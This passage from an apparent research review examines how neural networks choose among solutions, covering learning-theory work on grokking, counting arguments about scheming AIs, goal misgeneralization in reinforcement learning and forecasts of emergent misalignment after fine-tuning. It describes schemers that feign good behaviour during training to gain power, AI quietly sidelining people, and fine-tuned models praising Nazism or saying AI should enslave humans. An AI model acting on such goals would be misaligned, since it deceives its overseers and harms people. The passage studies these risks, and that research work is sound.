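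A direct test needs two solutions with the same training loss, and grokking provides them. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime p. The hidden units square their inputs, which makes it possible to derive λ from the architecture. For a typical solution that uses all K hidden units, provided K is not too large, the formula is

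λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

In experiments, the estimated λ of the final network did grow in proportion to both K and p. With p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units, the networks soon fitted the training data but at first failed on new pairs of numbers. The estimated λ, averaged over 100 random seeds, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new pairs climbed, while training accuracy hardly changed. One would expect this if training moved from a complex solution to a simpler one that fits equally well.

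The formulas do not establish that the general solution is simpler. For these values of p and K, they give about 81,000 for the general solution and at most about 27,000 for the memorizing one, which would make the memorizing one simpler. But the two figures are not comparable, because the second treats the first layer as frozen and counts only directions in the second layer. The evidence that the general solution has a lower λ therefore comes from the measured curve. Cullen and colleagues attribute the timing of the switch to the training dynamics, which their theory does not cover.

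### Where the simpler solution comes first

When the simpler solution fits slightly worse, the free-energy formula predicts the reverse order, from simple to complex. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to explain why transformers trained on Raventós and colleagues' regression problem sometimes approach ridge regression and later memorize the training tasks.

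The reasoning matches that of Wurgaft and colleagues, with λ in place of file size. With few tasks, memorizing should have a lower λ than ridge regression, so training should go straight to memorizing. With more tasks, memorizing should have the higher λ, so the network should learn ridge regression first.

Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on between one and 32,768 tasks, and also on an unlimited supply. By the end of training, transformers given up to 128 tasks had memorized them, while those given 362 or more behaved like ridge regression. With 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression during training and then rose again. The estimated λ of the memorizing transformers increased with the number of tasks, and passed that of ridge regression at about the number where this fall and rise first appeared.

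Two results fit less well. The λ of the memorizing transformers stopped rising above 32 tasks, perhaps because these transformers only partly carried out the memorizing strategy. Also, a Bayesian learner with enough data should always end up memorizing, because memorizing has the lower loss, but transformers above the threshold showed no sign of moving away from ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues considered limited capacity and insufficient training as explanations but reached no firm conclusion.

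The explanation also needed trained networks, because the value of λ depends on the architecture and Carroll and colleagues could not calculate it from the mathematical definitions of the two strategies. They took the value for ridge regression from transformers that had already learned it. This would be a serious obstacle to forecasting, because anyone comparing two rules this way must first produce a network that follows each. Barez and colleagues judge the evidence on λ to be largely retrospective, and say nobody has yet demonstrated that a transition can be predicted beforehand. AISI lists as an open problem whether measuring λ during training could predict changes in a model's capabilities or honesty.

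### Simple substitutes for human values

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that a preference for low λ could make AI systems harder to align. Most alignment methods work by changing the training data, for instance by adding examples of good behaviour or human judgments of a model's answers. Suppose developers do this so well that only the intended behaviour has the lowest possible loss. Human values involve many exceptions and subtle distinctions, so a network may need a high λ to represent them. A cruder rule that complies on most training inputs could have a slightly higher loss but a much lower λ.

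In the numerical example, solution A would be the crude rule and solution B would be the intended one. A Bayesian learner with 50,000 examples would adopt the crude rule, even though the data are sufficient to identify the intended one. More data would eventually correct this mistake, unless the crude rule fits the training data perfectly. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that developers often compress models to run them on phones or robots, which also trades accuracy for simplicity.

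They think some of the simple substitutes could be dangerous because real data contain patterns we would not want an AI system to act on. Gaining resources or influence helps with many goals, so a network might learn such behaviour thoroughly from varied examples. A very capable system might also learn that humans make comparatively poor decisions, and sideline people without openly contradicting them.

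The argument establishes a possible mechanism but not its likelihood. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues do not estimate λ for an aligned solution or for any of the substitutes, and they acknowledge that the theorems concern Bayesian learners rather than gradient descent. A low λ is also not bad in itself, since the solution people wanted in the addition task was the simpler one. The argument therefore depends on whether the intended values are harder for a network to represent than their substitutes, which is not obvious for a language model that has already learned a great deal about human values from text.

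### Counting goals

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines another argument, based on counting the goals that would lead to good behaviour in training. Carlsmith uses "schemer" for a model that behaves well in training to gain power later. A model that behaves well because it wants what its developers intended needs a fairly specific goal, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because power would help with nearly all of them. Far more goals therefore produce good behaviour through scheming. Carlsmith does not treat all these goals as equally likely. He relies on a looser version of the argument, which is that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight unless we have a reason to think that training avoids it.

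In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalize. A network that has fitted its training data could give any answers on new inputs, and nearly all possible sets of answers are bad. By this count, networks should overfit severely, but they usually don't. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting possibilities is no guide to how probable they are without some reason to weight them equally.

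Defenders of counting arguments reply that one should count the programs or weight settings that produce each input-output function, whereas the overfitting argument gives every function the same weight. If every program is a string of 20 bits, a rule that takes 5 bits to specify leaves 15 bits free, so 32,768 programs implement it. Only 32 programs implement a rule that takes 15 bits. Counting programs therefore favours simple rules, which would explain why networks generalize.

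But this reply also changes the argument about scheming, because the complexity of each goal now matters as well as the number of goals. Suppose the intended goal takes 10 bits to specify and there are 100 scheming goals. If each scheming goal takes 15 bits, the scheming programs outnumber the intended ones by about three to one. If each takes 20 bits, the intended programs outnumber the scheming ones by about ten to one. Nobody knows these figures for a real network.

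However, the success of ordinary generalization doesn't rule out scheming. The counting arguments for overfitting and scheming have the same form, but testing a network on fresh samples from the training source can detect overfitting and not scheming. An overfitted network makes mistakes on those samples, while a schemer would do well on them.

### From counting to volume

For a network, the equivalent of counting programs is measuring volumes in weight space. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of choosing among functions that fit the same data. The first was to draw weights at random and keep only those that fit every training example, so that a function's chance of being selected depends only on its volume in weight space. The second was ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

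In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers learned to separate odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images. Networks counted as the same function if they gave the same answers on 100 test images, so there were 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions that fit the training data. If all were equally likely, the average error would be 50%, and only about one function in 10²⁵ would make three mistakes or fewer. Across a million training runs, the average error was 1.88%, and a few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the runs.

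Sampling by volume gave an average error of 1.61% and favoured the same few tens of functions. For the most common functions, the probabilities under SGD and under sampling by volume usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Functions that appeared in both samples made up 97.7% of the SGD results and 99.96% of the results from sampling by volume. The researchers found similar correlations with other optimizers, with convolutional networks and with a network that classified film reviews. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had already reported a similar match for functions of yes-or-no inputs.

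These results support both Belrose and Pope's objection to counting functions equally and the reply that one should count weight settings. Mingard and colleagues conclude that most of the preference for simple functions exists before training, in how the architecture turns weights into functions. If so, researchers could in principle estimate the probability of each rule without training any networks.

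The experiments support a narrower claim. Drawing random weights until some of them fit 10,000 images would take too long, so the researchers used a formula for extremely wide networks. The formula relies on a fixed kernel, so it leaves out feature learning. The test images also came from the same source as the training images, so the comparison does not cover rules that disagree only on unfamiliar inputs.

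Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured volumes around individual trained networks. (Belrose also co-wrote the objection to counting arguments.) They moved away from the trained weights in many random directions and recorded how far they could go before the network's outputs changed noticeably. This method estimates the volume itself, whereas λ describes only how fast the volume shrinks, so it could distinguish two solutions with the same λ. For a Pythia model with 31 million weights, they estimated the chance of randomly drawing a network that behaves nearly the same as the trained one at one in 10 to the power of 360 million.

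Scherlis and Belrose also trained an image classifier to do well on its training data but badly on a second, held-out set of images. By the end of training, this "poisoned" network occupied a smaller volume than a normally trained one, as expected if networks that generalize badly take up less of the weight space. Early in training, though, its volume was larger. The simplest version of the method for estimating volume typically gives answers that are too small by millions of orders of magnitude. They improved on it by searching more often in flat directions, but do not know how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

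They doubt that training real networks amounts to sampling weights by volume. Gradient descent moves much faster down steep directions than along flat ones, so it does not visit all the good solutions within a valley evenly. They find it more plausible that the probability of training ending in a given valley is roughly proportional to that valley's volume. Even that can fail, as in the attention model, where most runs ended at the worse of two minima because the path towards it was steeper at the start. Scherlis and Belrose suggest instead measuring the volume of starting weights from which training reaches a given behaviour. With the usual random starting weights, this is almost exactly the probability that training will produce that behaviour.

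## What can theory say about the goals of agents trained by reward?

Most of the theories so far describe networks that learn from labelled examples. The CoinRun agent had no labels. It tried out actions, and the training algorithm made actions more likely if they were followed by a high reward. Such training is harder to analyse for two reasons. The reward often arrives after many actions, so it is unclear which of them led to it. The agent's actions also determine what it sees next, so its training data change as its weights change.

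### Rewards that depend on many choices

*The RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) adapts the teacher-student model to delayed rewards. The student is a perceptron that receives T random inputs in each episode and makes a yes-or-no choice for each one. A teacher perceptron defines the correct choices, but the student never sees them. In the main version, the student receives a reward only if all T choices are correct, and training then reinforces every choice in that episode. With T = 12, a student that guesses succeeds on average in one of 4,096 episodes.

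When the number of inputs is large, the student's progress depends on its overlap with the teacher, ρ, and on the length of its weight vector. The probability that a single choice is correct is P = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π. If the length stays fixed and failed episodes incur a penalty, the equations of Patel and colleagues combine into

dρ/dt = (r + p)(1 − ρ²)P^(T−1)/√(2π) − ρ[(r² − p²)P^T + p²]/(2T).

Here t is the number of episodes divided by the number of inputs, and r and p are the reward and the penalty, each multiplied by the learning rate. The first term describes what the student learns from successful episodes. It is tiny at first, so the student spends a long time on a plateau before improving quickly. The second term describes the noise in the updates. A penalty increases the first term but also adds noise after every failed episode.

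For T = 13 and r = 1, the equation gives these results for a student that starts with random weights:

| Penalty p | Final overlap ρ | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 91% |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 91% |
| 0.3 | 0.055 | 52% |
| 1 | 0.005 | 50% |

With a penalty of 0.3, a student that started with an overlap above about 0.33 would still reach 0.96. Patel and colleagues call this phase "hybrid-hard" because a good solution exists but training from a random start will probably end at a bad one. With a penalty of 1, only the bad solution remains.

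The model also shows a trade-off between speed and accuracy. If a reward requires only some of the 13 choices to be correct, the student earns rewards sooner and learns faster at first. But training also reinforces the wrong choices in rewarded episodes, so the final overlap is lower. The researchers saw the same pattern in a modified version of the video game Bossfight, in which the agent can only dodge. Agents with four lives learned faster, but agents with one life eventually played better. In Pong, agents that had to survive longer to earn a reward learned more slowly, although training ended before their final accuracy was clear.

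Like the earlier teacher-student models, the RL perceptron has only one correct rule, so it does not model a choice between goals. It covers delayed rewards, but the student's choices do not affect which inputs it sees next, so the model leaves out the second difficulty, that an agent's behaviour changes its data.

### When training can end in different places

*Why Do Animals Need Shaping?* (2024) extends the RL perceptron to tasks that combine several simpler skills. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (Vastola, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models something closer to a choice between goals. Its agent picks one number per episode. It receives a reward for landing near a target number and a penalty for effort, which is lowest at zero. Training can end with the agent picking numbers near the target or near zero, where it avoids effort but misses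 the target.

In the simplest version, both outcomes are possible only if the combined spread of the target and the agent's random exploration is less than about 38% of the distance from zero to the target. The starting weights then determine which one occurs. Vastola and colleagues found that it helps to explore widely at first and more narrowly later, unless the change comes so early that the agent gets stuck near zero. But the two outcomes generally earn different rewards, so the model doesn't show what determines which goal an agent learns when several earn the same reward.

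If every answer earns either 0 or 1, many policies (rules for choosing actions) may earn 1 every time. *RL's Razor* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the closest of these to the starting policy, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. If the policy can represent any distribution, this preserves the odds between the correct answers. For example, a model that initially gives one correct answer 6% of the time and the other 2% of the time would end up giving them 75% and 25% of the time. The result only covers situations that occur in training. If two goals require the same actions there but different actions elsewhere, it doesn't determine what the agent will do elsewhere.

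*Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (2024) shows that, for controllers of simple physical systems, performance from new starting states depends on how much the system explores when it starts from the training states. The system's own motion can therefore supply some of the missing data. But the theory covers only how well a controller pursues a single goal, so it can't predict which goal an agent will adopt.

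*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) adapts singular learning theory to agents by replacing the loss with *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent earns. The theory predicts that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret, and an agent in a grid world developed in such stages. To predict which of two goals with the same regret an agent will adopt, researchers would again need to know both learning coefficients in advance.

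### Average reward and worst-case regret

Minimizing regret can also help prevent unintended goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* compares the usual training objective, which maximizes average reward over the training levels, with one that minimizes the highest regret on any level.

In one of its examples, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for the true goal. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every optimal policy for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is *distinguishing* if some optimal policy for the proxy falls short of optimal on the true goal by more than a chosen amount C.

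Suppose that the total reward on each level lies between 0 and 1, and that a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the later levels are distinguishing. Suppose also that training ends with a policy whose average reward is within ε of the maximum. By the first theorem, if α is at most ε, this policy could pursue the proxy perfectly on the later levels and fall short on the true goal by more than βC.

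This holds because a policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. If 1% of the levels are distinguishing, a policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, which is close enough if training stops within 0.02 of the maximum. Friedl and colleagues prove a similar result for perfect training when two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation.

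The second theorem covers policies whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum. Such a policy falls short on the true goal by at most ε on average, whatever mix of levels it meets later. In this setting the agent can observe which level it is in, so a perfect policy would have zero regret everywhere. The minimum is therefore zero, and any policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε on every level. A mouse that ignores the cheese doesn't meet this condition, even if only one level in a million has the cheese somewhere else.

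This guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Training must be able to include distinguishing levels, and the reward must be correct on them. The adversary that selects the levels must be able to find those with the highest regret. If it is imperfect, the guarantee weakens in proportion to its error.

The researchers tested both objectives in three grid worlds and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. In the second world, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish. In the third, the agent collects keys to open chests. Keys are scarce in most training levels, so an agent can learn to collect more than it needs.

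With ordinary training on randomly selected levels, agents in the corner and key worlds pursued the proxy unless about 10% or more of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish world, 1% was enough to prevent this. The regret-based methods needed fewer distinguishing levels in most cases. In the corner world, all of them prevented proxy pursuit at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. The most advanced method selects levels with high regret and edits them to create similar ones. When it could calculate each level's maximum reward exactly, it worked in all three worlds at every share above zero, including 0.001%.

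At 0%, the method succeeded only if its edits could turn ordinary levels into distinguishing ones. In the key world, it also did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the maximum reward from the agent's own attempts. Agents there rarely get a high reward by chance on distinguishing levels, so the method underestimated the regret on those levels and underused them.

The theorems describe which policies an objective allows, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* states that it does not model inductive bias. The theory can't predict which of several proxies an agent will learn, or whether it will learn any. The 1% and 10% thresholds come from experiments, because the theory provides no way to calculate ε for a particular training run. But no one has to identify the proxy in advance to train on worst-case regret, since the adversary only has to find levels where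 the agent does badly.

### Safe behaviour on new tasks

An agent may also learn to perform new tasks without learning to perform them safely. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that this is partly because safe behaviour depends on the task in a more complicated way than behaviour that only has to complete it. They measure this with a *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio of the change in the best policy to the change in the task. When the constant is high, two similar tasks can require very different behaviour, so training on one may prepare the agent poorly for the other.

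Their theory covers a system whose state x changes according to

next state = Ax + Bu + Dw,

where u is the agent's action and w is a disturbance. The reward is −xᵀQx − uᵀRu, and the matrix Q defines the task by specifying which deviations matter. The ordinary controller maximizes the expected reward, while the safe controller maximizes the reward under the worst disturbances of limited size. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the rule that assigns a controller to each task, then under certain conditions

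L(safe) ≥ a³ / (‖A‖(2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)) × L(ordinary).

The double bars denote the size of a matrix, and a, which is at most 1, measures how well the matrices line up. For a system with a single state variable and B = R = 1, the factor is 1/(6A). It is about 17 for A = 0.01 but only 0.83 for A = 0.2, where the theorem doesn't show that safety is harder. In numerical tests, the safe constant was consistently larger, even where the theorem didn't guarantee this or its conditions didn't hold.

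Slutzky and colleagues then trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. One agent steered a simulated quadcopter to different locations. Its safe teachers either avoided dangerous areas or coped with disturbing forces. Another agent was a small Llama language model that imitated GPT-5.2 on customer-management tasks, where safety included warning the user about invalid email addresses. The table gives the average imitation errors, which are comparable only within each setting:

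| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, limited data | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| | Ordinary | 1.4 | 34 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids dangerous areas | 0.6 | 145 |
| | Safe, copes with disturbances | 0.7 | 194 |
| | Ordinary | 0.3 | 25 |
| Language model | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| | Ordinary | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The language model's results are the most relevant to current agents. It imitated both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but its error on new tasks was about 50% higher when it imitated the safe teacher. Good safety results on familiar tasks are therefore weak evidence of safety on new ones.

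The theory predicts that safety will be harder to generalize, but not what the agent will do when it fails. The agents also learned by imitation rather than from rewards, so the experiments don't show whether reward training would have the same problem.

### Forecasting goals from the network

Alignment researchers have also tried to predict, before training, which goals a neural network will favour. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a forum post from 2022, begins with the CoinRun agent and proposes using the neural tangent kernel for this. The kernel can be read as a prior, a probability distribution over the answers a network might give before it sees any data. To compare two ways of generalizing, one writes down the answers each would give on new inputs and calculates which set is more probable, given the training answers.

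For example, take a learner that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. Suppose it has learned to output +1 on the input (2, 1). On the input (2, −1), where the two cues conflict, its output has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 3.2. An output of +1, which follows the larger cue, is about 1.5 times as likely as −1.

The post explains this method and plots the kernel's eigenvectors for a small network with a single input. Most of them look like sine waves. The post does not make a forecast for CoinRun. Its answer to what the theory implies for alignment is "Unfortunately, not too much." The main obstacle it gives is not knowing how to express an abstract property, such as whether a network is deceptive, in terms of these waves.

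The method also gave puzzling results in a simpler test. In the comments, one author compared its forecasts with the outputs of a network trained on five data points. At one new point, the kernel correctly favoured a value above a straight line between the neighbouring points, but that value was about 3, far above the network's output. At another, it favoured a value in the wrong direction. The author suspected a mistake in the theory or the code.

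*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, another forum post from 2022, conjectures that training favours simple goals, because a simple goal should fix fewer of a network's weights. This is a version of the volume argument, applied to existing trained agents.

In CoinRun, "go to the end" seems simpler than "pick up the coin and go to the end". In the grid world with monsters, "collect shields and apples" seems simpler than collecting shields only while monsters are present. A third agent earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. It first chopped trees regardless of how many remained, and later learned to stop when there were six or fewer.

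These examples fit the conjecture, but their outcomes were already known, and the post didn't measure how many weights each goal required. The tree example also shows only that a simple policy came first, since the later policy earned more reward. The post also acknowledges that the weights encode a policy, and that a goal that is easy to state may require a complicated one. To "get the coin", for example, the network has to recognize the coin in an image and find a way to it.

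Two experiments were proposed but not run for lack of time. The first would slightly change a trained network's weights several hundred times, retrain each copy and measure how many dimensions the resulting solutions occupy. The second would replace some of the weights at random to see how easily the behaviour breaks. One commenter suspected that the order in which a network learns different behaviours matters more than the volume of the solutions. The results with attention layers support that suspicion.

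Brown and Young have come closer to predicting which goal an agent will learn. In their simplest experiments, each agent trained in mazes that contained one type of object, such as a red cross, so "go to red objects" and "go to crosses" earned the same reward. Their model assigns a value to each colour and shape, and adds the two to predict how attractive an object will be to the agent. Training raises the values of the goal object's colour and shape in a fixed ratio. If the value of shape rises four times as much as that of colour, an agent trained on red crosses will value a blue cross 80% as much as a red one, and a red ring 20% as much.

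The same calculation can cover several stages of training. If the agent next trains on red rings, it assigns less value to the ring shape because it already values red. The ring shape reaches 64% of the value of a full goal, compared with 80% if the agent had trained on red rings from the start. The real agents also showed this kind of interference.

Brown and Young fitted a model with 57 constants to the behaviour of 298 agents. When they fitted it only to agents trained on a single goal, it still predicted the preferences of agents trained on two goals in succession. This is a useful forecast on inputs where the rules disagree, but not a full advance prediction, because the model takes the list of features as given and the researchers had to learn from trained agents how much each feature counts. They also trained only one agent for each training history, so they couldn't measure how much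 the preferences vary between random starts.

### A solvable model of CoinRun

None of these theories combines everything that mattered in CoinRun. A suitable model would need two goals that earn exactly the same reward in training, features that differ in availability, and an agent whose actions determine what it sees.

One could start with the RL perceptron and make two groups of inputs agree throughout training. Measuring a separate overlap for each group would show which one the student relied on, and the strength of each group's signal could represent its availability. The model would also need to let earlier choices affect later inputs, because even a very small example shows that this can determine the outcome.

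Suppose an agent moves right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(w₁ + w₂c))) and otherwise moves left, where c is +1 when it sees a coin on its right, −1 when it sees one on its left, and 0 when it sees none. An episode lasts ten steps. The coin comes into view after eight moves to the right, and the agent earns a reward only if it moves right all ten times. The weights w₁ and w₂ start at zero, and only rewarded episodes change them.

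Each rewarded episode increases w₁ at every step, but w₂ only at the last two steps, when the coin is visible, so w₂ never exceeds a fifth of w₁. If the coin later appears on the left, w₁ − w₂ is still positive, and the agent will usually run right, away from the coin. If the coin had been visible at every step of training, the two weights would have grown equally and the agent would have had no preference between left and right in this situation.

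This example gives a forecast without fitted constants, but someone had to choose both cues and decide when the coin becomes visible. A realistic model would have to derive the cues from the pixels. It would also need a critic, which estimates future reward and so affects how strongly training reinforces each action. In CoinRun, the critic learned its own unintended rule. Patel and colleagues say a theory that covers both the policy and the critic is still elusive, because the two influence each other as they learn.

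## How well can anyone forecast the generalization of fine-tuned language models?

Developers often *fine-tune* a language model, which means they continue its training on a smaller set of examples. For *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 examples. Each was a request for help with code and an answer that contained a security flaw, with no explanation. As one would expect, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new coding tasks. But it also gave malicious advice in reply to harmless questions, praised Nazi ideology and asserted that AI should enslave humans.

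Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*. On a few selected questions unrelated to code, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. With the later GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The rate depends a good deal on the questions. On 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance, it was only 6% for GPT-4o, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

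At least two rules fit the 6,000 examples: "put security flaws into code, and otherwise behave as before" and "be harmful". They differ only on requests outside the training data. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not learn the broad rule. Models fine-tuned on the same insecure code did not learn it either when the user in the examples had asked for flawed code, for instance for teaching, so the code alone cannot be the cause. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a model that had received no training as an assistant, so it does not depend on a particular developer's safety training. They call for a science of alignment that can predict when fine-tuning of this kind will cause misalignment.

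### Why would the broad rule win?

Soligo, Turner and colleagues argue that the broad rule is easier to learn. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the evidence as two measures, efficiency and stability. An efficient solution fits the training data with a small change to the weights, and a stable one still fits after small disturbances to them. Both ideas are familiar from simpler networks, where gradient descent tends to find solutions close to its starting point and where flat valleys take up more of the weight space. This explanation of emergent misalignment is the closest to the mathematical theories. But like the learning coefficient, these measures require a trained model that follows each rule, so they can explain the outcome but not forecast it.

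Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the broad solution by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No run fitted the training data as well as the others while behaving clearly better on unrelated questions. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew as the training loss fell. Changing the schedule is a fairly mild intervention, though, and changing which layers can learn has a larger effect.

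### Forecasts from other models

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, carried out the broadest test of forecasting so far. They chose 24 traits, such as cooperation, narcissism, power-seeking and claiming to be sentient, and fine-tuned three models on 50 example answers for each trait. Another language model then scored the fine-tuned models on all 24 traits. The change in one trait after training on another is called *spillover*, and each model has 552 ordered pairs of traits in which to measure it. Two were versions of Qwen3.5 with nine billion weights, one trained as an assistant and one not. The third was Nemotron 3 Super, with 120 billion weights.

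The researchers compared the measured spillover with several forecasts. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a forecast put all the effects in the right order, and a correlation of 0 would mean that it ordered them no better than chance.

| Forecast | Rank correlation | What the forecaster needs |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover in the other two models | 0.71 | other models fine-tuned on the same data |
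| Effect of a system prompt asking for the trait | 0.58 | answers from the model before fine-tuning |
| Average effect of training on the other traits | 0.58 | many fine-tuned copies of the same model |
| Claude Opus 5.5's forecast | at most 0.35 | a description of the experiment |
| Effect of training on neutral data | 0.34 | a few fine-tuned copies of the same model |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 | findings from psychology |
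| The model's forecast about itself | 0.24 | answers from the model before fine-tuning |
| The reverse effect, of the second trait on the first | 0.18 | many fine-tuned copies of the same model |

The best forecasts in this table all extrapolate from measurements. Even a correlation of 0.71 leaves about half of the variation in rank unexplained, although some of that may be noise, since Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once. Forecasting from the average effect of the other traits reaches 0.58 without any information about the trait in question, so a theory that claims to explain how one trait affects another should at least beat that. In the Qwen assistant, this average effect had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the assistant and the version without assistant training. Much of the spillover may therefore come from fine-tuning undoing some of the earlier training,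 whatever the new data contain.

Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts provide a rough test of some theories. In eight versions of the task, the researchers told Claude to assume a particular account of generalization, such as simplicity bias. No account clearly improved its forecasts. This is only weak evidence against the mathematics of simplicity bias, because Claude had only a verbal summary and couldn't calculate which feature is simplest for a given model. But it does suggest that the summary alone is of little use for forecasting.

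Some of the effects would have been hard to guess. In all three models, training on cooperative answers increased compliance with harmful requests, by an average of 0.84 standard deviations, and training a model to claim sentience raised its self-preservation by 1.10. The source of the example answers can also matter, which a forecast based only on their subject would miss. In a separate experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on answers from other models that were not designed to teach any particular trait. Llama's traits moved towards those of the model that wrote the answers, with a correlation of 0.90 for Qwen3-8B but only 0.38 for a Nemotron model.

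### From one subject to another

Forecasting becomes easier if the question is how far a single trait will spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave such answers on others. Across model families, learning rates and training lengths, the two rates approximately followed

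Φ⁻¹(rate outside the training subject) = α + β·Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α and β depend on the two subjects. Suppose that α is −1 and β is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions should then do so for 16% of the questions on the other subject, and a model with a rate of 90% should reach 41%.

For 14 pairs of subjects, this relation accounted for at least 90% of the variation among fully fine-tuned models. In a harder test, which fitted the line to four models and predicted the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe answers. Sycophancy was easier to predict because it spread almost completely, so assuming the same rate on every subject would have worked nearly as well. For unsafe answers, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16 on one pair of subjects, while the other four models had slopes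 between 0.39 and 0.66.

Lowering the learning rate, training for less time or penalizing large weights mostly moved a model down the same line. Less unsafe behaviour spread because the model had learned less of it. But training only the last three layers reduced the slope. For models trained on medical data and tested on do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.37 when only the last three layers were trained and 0.63 when only the first three were. Mukherjee and colleagues do not know why. Adding a direction for unsafe behaviour to the activations of single layers did not reproduce the pattern.

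The relation is an empirical regularity, which Mukherjee and colleagues adapted from earlier work on the accuracy of classifiers. Nobody has derived α or β from the data and the architecture. To use the relation, a developer also needs the rate on the training subject, which they can only measure after fine-tuning. They can use it to avoid testing a model on every subject, but not to anticipate problems before the training run.

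### Before any fine-tuning

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to give such a warning. They run the candidate training examples through the model before fine-tuning, record its internal state at the end of each example and average these states. They then add a multiple of the average to the model's internal states while it answers test questions. They intend this to imitate the effect of training on the examples without changing any weights.

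The test used training sets that looked harmless but were designed to make a model favour pandas, Ronald Reagan, the United Kingdom or New York City. People and language models had removed examples that seemed related to the target. For Qwen3-14B, the percentages of answers that named the target were:

| Target | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
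| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom are good. For Reagan the direction is right but the size is far off, and for New York City the direction is wrong. With a larger Qwen model, the method forecast that 23.2% of answers would name pandas, but 63.4% did. In every case, Wang and colleagues tried a range of multiples and used the best result as the forecast. Someone with a new dataset would not know which multiple to choose, so their forecasts would probably be less accurate than these.

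Still, keyword searches and a language model that read the data found nothing suspicious in any of these sets, and the forecast took roughly a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning, so it might be worth having as a warning. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a related proposal, which checks whether training examples point along "persona vectors", directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as evil.

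Another method predicts which questions will bring out the misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured the distance of 822 test prompts from the average training prompt in the activations of the model before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. This correlation is for groups of up to 20 prompts, so it would be weaker for single prompts. It also comes from the layer where the relation was strongest, though the pattern appeared in many layers. The original models hardly showed the pattern.

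Kernel theory gives a reason to expect something like this, since a training step changes the outputs most on inputs that the kernel measures as similar to the training example. But Li and colleagues measure similarity with activations rather than the neural tangent kernel, and don't derive their measure from the equations of training. Their measure ranks the prompts but doesn't predict how harmful the answers will be overall. Zhang and colleagues used activations from before fine-tuning in a similar way. Their formula explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions, after they fitted it to the scores of fine-tuned models.

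### What sort of character would write this?

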